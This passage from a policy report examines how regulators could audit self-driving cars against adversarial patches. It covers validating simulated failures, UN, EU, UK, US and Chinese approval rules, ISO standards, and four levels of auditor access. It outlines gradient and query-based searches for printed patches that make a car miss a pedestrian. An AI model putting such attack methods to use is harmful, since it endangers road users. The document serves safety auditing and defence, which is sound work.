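| Render recorded frames unchanged | Does the network already fail on renderings? | Carried out on ordinary scenes by Lindström and colleagues |
| Insert an ordinary control object | Would any object in that place cause the failure? | Carried out in several searches for harmful objects |
| Compare the evidence that the network uses | Does it reach the same output for the same reason? | Carried out on diffusion images; a proposal for NeRF and Gaussian scenes |
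| Repeat the failure in a second renderer | Does it depend on one renderer's flaws? | Carried out only in part, from a NeRF to CARLA |
| Build the object and repeat the drive | Does it happen in reality? | Carried out with a model car; a proposal for a full-size car on a test track |

Comparing the optimised object with a plain control object needs care, because the renderer may draw the optimised one less accurately, especially if the search gave it a fine pattern. Repeating the comparison in a second renderer tests for this. The two renderers should differ in design, such as a NeRF and a Gaussian scene, but both would depend on the same photographs, so they could share errors in areas the photographs don't cover. A failure that occurs in only one renderer may still be real, because the other may have blurred away the pattern that caused it.

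Only a physical replay removes the renderer altogether. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) rebuilt rendered cabin scenes in a real car, with a doll in place of a baby, and compared the tested system's answers on 53 pairs of images. In 89% of comparisons, the system was right on both images or wrong on both.

The rate of agreement between simulated and real outcomes doesn't show what share of simulated failures are real. If a system fails in 10 of 100 rendered scenes but succeeds in all 100 real counterparts, the agreement is 90% even though every simulated failure was false. A replay on a test track should therefore count separately how many simulated failures recur. It should also include some drives that the software passed in simulation, because Shen and colleagues' robot failed on a route where its simulated success rate was 100%.

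A full replay is expensive, and dangerous if the failure is a collision. Mixed reality, in which a physical vehicle drives among simulated objects, is a possible intermediate step. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that mixed reality brought camera and lidar data closer to the real world than pure simulation. But the inserted object is still a rendering, so a failure in mixed reality needs the same control object as one in simulation.

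## What official safety audits require

Approval authorities assess a driving system mainly from documents its manufacturer wrote. They also run some tests on the vehicle, but the published rules don't routinely give them access to the perception network's weights, which the strongest attacks require. In Europe, Japan and many other markets, an authority must approve a new type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the government mostly acts after something has gone wrong.

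### Cybersecurity approval under UN Regulation 155

The existing rule that comes closest to adversarial attacks is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe. It is in force and applies to cars, lorries, trailers and motorcycles that have at least one electronic control unit. The manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for the way it manages cybersecurity. Each vehicle type then needs its own approval, for which the authority or its testing body does the following:

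1. It checks documents, including the manufacturer's risk assessment, its test results and its account of supplier risks.
2. It tests a vehicle of that type to see whether the documented security measures exist. It tests a sample of the risks, with a focus on those that the assessment rates as high.
3. It refuses approval if the risk assessment is incomplete, if the manufacturer tested too little, or if the authority has too little information to judge.

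The manufacturer's own assessment therefore influences what the authority tests in the second step. If the manufacturer rates printed patches as a low risk, the authority may never test the car against one, though it is free to.

Whether the regulation covers such a patch is debatable. It defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. Malicious software that alters camera frames clearly fits, but a poster beside the road leaves every component untouched. But the regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, with the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor, and a poster in front of a camera isn't so different. Manufacturers also have to consider relevant threats not on the list. An authority could probably justify asking about patches.

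The regulation also requires vehicles to log data that helps investigators analyse attempted attacks. It does not specify whether this includes camera frames, which are needed to rerun the software on the original camera input. Manufacturers must manage risks from suppliers too, but this duty probably does not cover a firm that sells street photographs for a simulation library, because the photographs never enter the vehicle.

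### The global rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully automated driving, voting separately on two versions with identical requirements. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the versions belong to different treaties. Countries recognise one another's approvals under the 1958 agreement, but the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no mutual recognition. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, lists the two texts as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

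Regulation 185 is not in force at the end of 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation takes effect after that, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that the rules would take effect in about a month, which cannot be right for this regulation. The version under the 1998 agreement does not directly bind any country. The US road safety agency NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of it, and must explain in writing if it decides it cannot adopt it.

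Both versions require the manufacturer to run a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and reducing risks throughout the product's life. The manufacturer must also test in simulation, on a track and on the road, and monitor the vehicles after sale. The manufacturer's main document is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

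The auditor therefore judges an argument instead of applying a fixed test. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the rules rely more on these procedures and documents than on strict pass/fail criteria. This helps adversarial testing because a fixed list of patches would soon be out of date and manufacturers would train against it. But a safety case can pass without mentioning patches if neither the manufacturer nor the auditor thinks of them.

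Authorities can run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's results, but they don't have to. The draft, as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents most carmakers that sell in the United States, makes these tests available "at the option of the Contracting Party". According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of a British paper from September, some requirements in Regulation 185 have no instructions for assessing them.

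Work on a second phase has begun, and some of it concerns neural networks. In October 2026 Japan proposed a review of how the rules should treat driving systems that consist of a single AI model, because investigators find it hard to reproduce such a system's decisions or trace the cause of an accident. The Netherlands suggested regulating AI through another management system instead of test procedures for particular AI products. If the forum follows this suggestion, approval tests are unlikely to include gradient attacks.

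Driver assistance, where a person remains responsible for the car, falls under UN Regulation 171 and national approvals rather than the new rules. In November 2026, for example, Mercedes-Benz announced the first German approval for assisted driving from one address to another, according to CNA's *Mercedes gets German approval for assisted point-to-point driving*.

### When a simulation counts as evidence

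Manufacturers can use simulation for parts of an approval. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) notes that UN rules on emergency braking, automated lane keeping and driver assistance accept virtual results if the manufacturer validates them against physical tests. Regulation 171, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, has an annex on assessing the credibility of such simulations.

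The 2026 rules extend this approach to full automation. An amendment proposed in June (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026) would require manufacturers to document each simulation tool's purpose and limits. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reports that UN guidelines also recommend comparing virtual and physical results and justifying any use of the simulation beyond the situations compared.

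That last requirement is hard to meet for a reconstructed street. A carmaker might show that its perception network gives the same output on real and rendered frames along the recorded path. That result wouldn't justify a test in which the car swerves two metres to the side, because networks did noticeably worse there in the studies of rendered driving scenes. An adversarial search would need its own justification, because it looks for the unusual inputs that the comparison left out.

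*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* reports that the virtual tests of Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, allow idealised perception within their specified procedure. The simulator can then give the driving software the positions of other vehicles without producing an image for it to interpret. This is a reasonable way to test braking and steering, but it cannot find failures caused by attacks on segmentation, depth estimation or mapping. The survey states that qualifying a simulation in this way doesn't establish that perception is robust.

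*Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) reviews five approaches to judging simulations, including the EU's, and finds that they depend largely on what a model's supplier reports about it, with few ways to check independently. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents manufacturers, instead criticizes the UN's credibility requirements as extremely prescriptive because they extend to the qualifications of individual staff. Both criticisms can be true, since an auditor may receive detailed information about the staff who built a simulator and still have no way to run a test in it.

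### The European Union, Britain, the United States and China

The **European Union** has had its own rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in Regulation 2022/1426. According to its introduction, the regulation sets criteria for judging a manufacturer's safety concept and test results, "in particular validation results from virtual toolchains", and specifies what data manufacturers report once the vehicles are in use. Guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre includes a technical appendix on the credibility of such simulations.

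In **Britain**, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government must publish safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company is responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and official inspectors can investigate incidents. Much of this depends on secondary legislation, and in 2025 the government aimed to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

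The **United States** does not approve vehicles before sale. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be objective and measurable, so that manufacturers can check their own compliance. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that a safety case doesn't fit this model, and that NHTSA lacks the legal power to review one before a vehicle goes on sale. Manufacturers must report certain crashes. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and test methods, and is taking comments until July 2027.

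**China** is writing a mandatory national standard that builds on the global regulation. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) says the standard will contain more detailed requirements for Level 3 vehicles, which need a person as a fallback in some situations, and Level 4 vehicles, which don't. In late June the draft was complete and awaiting official approval, according to Beijing Daily's *中国牵头制定 全球首个自动驾驶全球技术法规获批* (2026). The standard will also add standardised test scenarios, which the UN rules lack. Fixed scenarios make manufacturers easier to compare, but a car can pass all of them and still fail near an adversarial patch that none of them includes.

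### Why the EU's AI Act mostly leaves cars out

The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses adversarial attacks more explicitly than any of the vehicle rules. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning and "adversarial examples", which the Act describes as inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes.

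As adopted, however, the Act doesn't apply Article 15 directly to type-approved cars. Under Article 2(2), only a handful of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in products that certain older EU laws already regulate, including those on vehicle approval and general vehicle safety.

The Act's requirements can still affect cars indirectly. Articles 107 and 109 amend the two vehicle laws so that the Commission has to take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components. "Take into account" is a weak phrase, though, and carmakers have no duty under these amendments until the Commission writes such a rule.

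### Three standards with a sticker in between

Much of the detail in a safety case comes from voluntary industry standards. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation lists two of the three standards discussed here, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434, among those carmakers already follow.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as when a camera system misses a pedestrian in low sun. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse by drivers. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers.

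ISO/SAE 21434 deals with deliberate attacks on a vehicle's electronics. Engineers list what an attacker might damage, work out the steps an attack would need, and rate how feasible it is. The standard prescribes no particular technical solution and has no dedicated test for neural networks, so the analysis covers adversarial patches only if an engineer includes them.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers unsafe behaviour caused by errors in a vehicle's AI components. A network that changes its output after a tiny change to the image has this kind of weakness, even if nobody exploits it. The standard does not specify how large a perturbation a network must withstand. Deliberate attacks fall more naturally under ISO/SAE 21434.

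Both the safety analysis and the security analysis may omit an adversarial sticker on a lamp post. The safety engineer may regard it as an attack and leave it to the security team, while the security engineer may see no attack because the camera recorded the street correctly and nobody tampered with the network. An auditor can check for this gap by asking which analysis includes the sticker.

### One audit with four kinds of access

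Suppose a regulator wants to know whether an advertising panel on a bus shelter could make a car fail to detect a pedestrian at the crossing beside it. The regulator has a closed track with a shelter and a dummy pedestrian. Its access to the car's systems determines what it can find out. The test results below are invented.

An auditor with access only to **documents** reads the risk assessment and asks for the manufacturer's patch tests. It is useful to ask how many steps the attack ran for, whether the manufacturer also tested an ordinary poster, and what it counted as a failure. Published studies have fallen short on each point.

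With a **vehicle and a track**, the auditor can photograph the shelter and build a surrogate scene. The auditor doesn't have the car's network, so the search for patches in that scene has to use public networks instead. The auditor prints the patches that fool them and drives towards the crossing 60 times with a patch on the panel and 60 times with an ordinary advertisement, alternating the two so that changes in light affect both equally.

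If the car fails to brake in 9 runs with the patch and 1 run with the advertisement, the patch is the likely cause, because a gap at least this large would occur in less than 2% of such trials if the patch made no difference. If the car brakes every time, the true failure rate with these patches is probably below 5%, by the same 3/n rule that applies to miles without a failure. But patches made for one segmentation network have mostly had little effect on others, so a car that is vulnerable to patches made for its own network might well pass.

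A **test interface** makes the search much stronger. The auditor sends camera frames to the driving software on a test bench and gets back its planned path. At ten queries a second, even an attack with as many queries as AdvSplat's would take less than a day, and nobody would block it. The auditor also has to check that the bench runs the same software version as the car, for example by comparing cryptographic fingerprints.

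An auditor who has the network's weights can use gradients to compute patches, averaging over many distances and angles, which is the method that produced the printed patches. The auditor can also measure the segmentation network's general sensitivity. Running three losses for 300 steps each on each of 500 recorded frames takes 450,000 gradient steps, or 12.5 hours at ten steps per second. For small changes, the auditor could also ask for a robustness certificate, but current certificates would stop applying once the panel filled much of the image.

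| Access | What a failure supports | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The manufacturer overlooked the threat or tested it badly | The manufacturer considered the threat |
| Vehicle and track | This patch makes this software version dangerous at this place | The car withstood these particular patches |
| Test interface | Someone who owns the car and can run its software could find a harmful patch | A query search of this size found nothing |
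| Weights | An attacker with the weights could find a harmful patch | An attack that breaks comparable networks didn't break this one |

The claims in the last two rows apply only to recorded frames. Digital patches lost much of their effect on simulated billboards, so the auditor should print the most damaging patches from the bench tests and repeat the 120 drives with them on the track. Before relying on a pass in the last row, the auditor should also confirm that the same attack defeats an unprotected network of a similar design.

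Regulation 155 might already support some of this. It requires manufacturers to give authorities enough information to do the checks properly, including trade secrets, which the authority must keep confidential. Manufacturers may keep some of the material themselves if they open it for inspection at the time of approval. An authority could argue that these provisions cover a test interface, or even the weights, but the text mentions neither, and a manufacturer would probably resist.

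### What manufacturers fear, and the case for outside access

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported ratifying the global regulation, but its comments on the draft express strong concern about confidentiality. A safety case describes years of engineering work, and every reviewer adds a risk of leaks. An auditor might learn how one company solved a problem and then expect a competitor to use the same solution. In the United States, safety documents could also become evidence against the manufacturer in a lawsuit. The Alliance wants confidentiality agreements for everyone with access, disclosure limited to what an assessment needs, and permission to use in-house reviewers who are organisationally separate from the developers.

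Misuse is also a serious concern. Adversarial patches made for one segmentation network work poorly on others, so keeping a network's weights secret helps protect the cars that run it. A leaked copy would remove that protection from all of them. The audit's findings are sensitive too, because a patch that makes a car miss a pedestrian is dangerous until the manufacturer has fixed the software in every affected vehicle.

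The history of segmentation defences provides the best argument for independent access. DDC-AT, an early form of adversarial training, seemed robust until other researchers' attacks defeated it, and they could run those attacks only because the trained network was public. Its developers need not have been dishonest, since they tested it with the attacks of their time. A carmaker's engineers could likewise overestimate the robustness of a network that no outsider ever tests, and an internal reviewer might share their assumptions.

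Auditors could get this access without taking the weights away by running their own attack code on the manufacturer's computers and keeping only the results. They could wait to publish anything about a working adversarial patch until the fix is in the cars. The manufacturer would have to provide some staff time and computing, and finding qualified people would remain a problem. The Alliance says that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft envisages. It uses this to argue against requiring reviews before sale, but the same shortage could equally justify letting university and commercial laboratories do part of the work.

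A carmaker that buys its driving system from a supplier may not have the model weights to show auditors. In October 2026, British officials presented a paper on approving driving systems separately from the vehicle, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises. A single independent audit could then cover several vehicle models. The paper also lists the risks that companies withhold information from one another and that nobody knows who is legally responsible. For adversarial tests that use the weights, auditing the supplier is more useful, but track tests still need the finished car, with its own camera positions and brakes.

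Software updates limit how long these results last, because an adversarial patch test applies to one set of model weights. Under the Dutch proposal for an AI management system, authorities would not have to reapprove the model after each update, which would save a great deal of work. An authority that accepted this could still store its harmful patches and recorded frames and rerun them on every new version, which would take a few hours on a test bench. The reruns would catch old failures that return, but finding new ones would require a new search.
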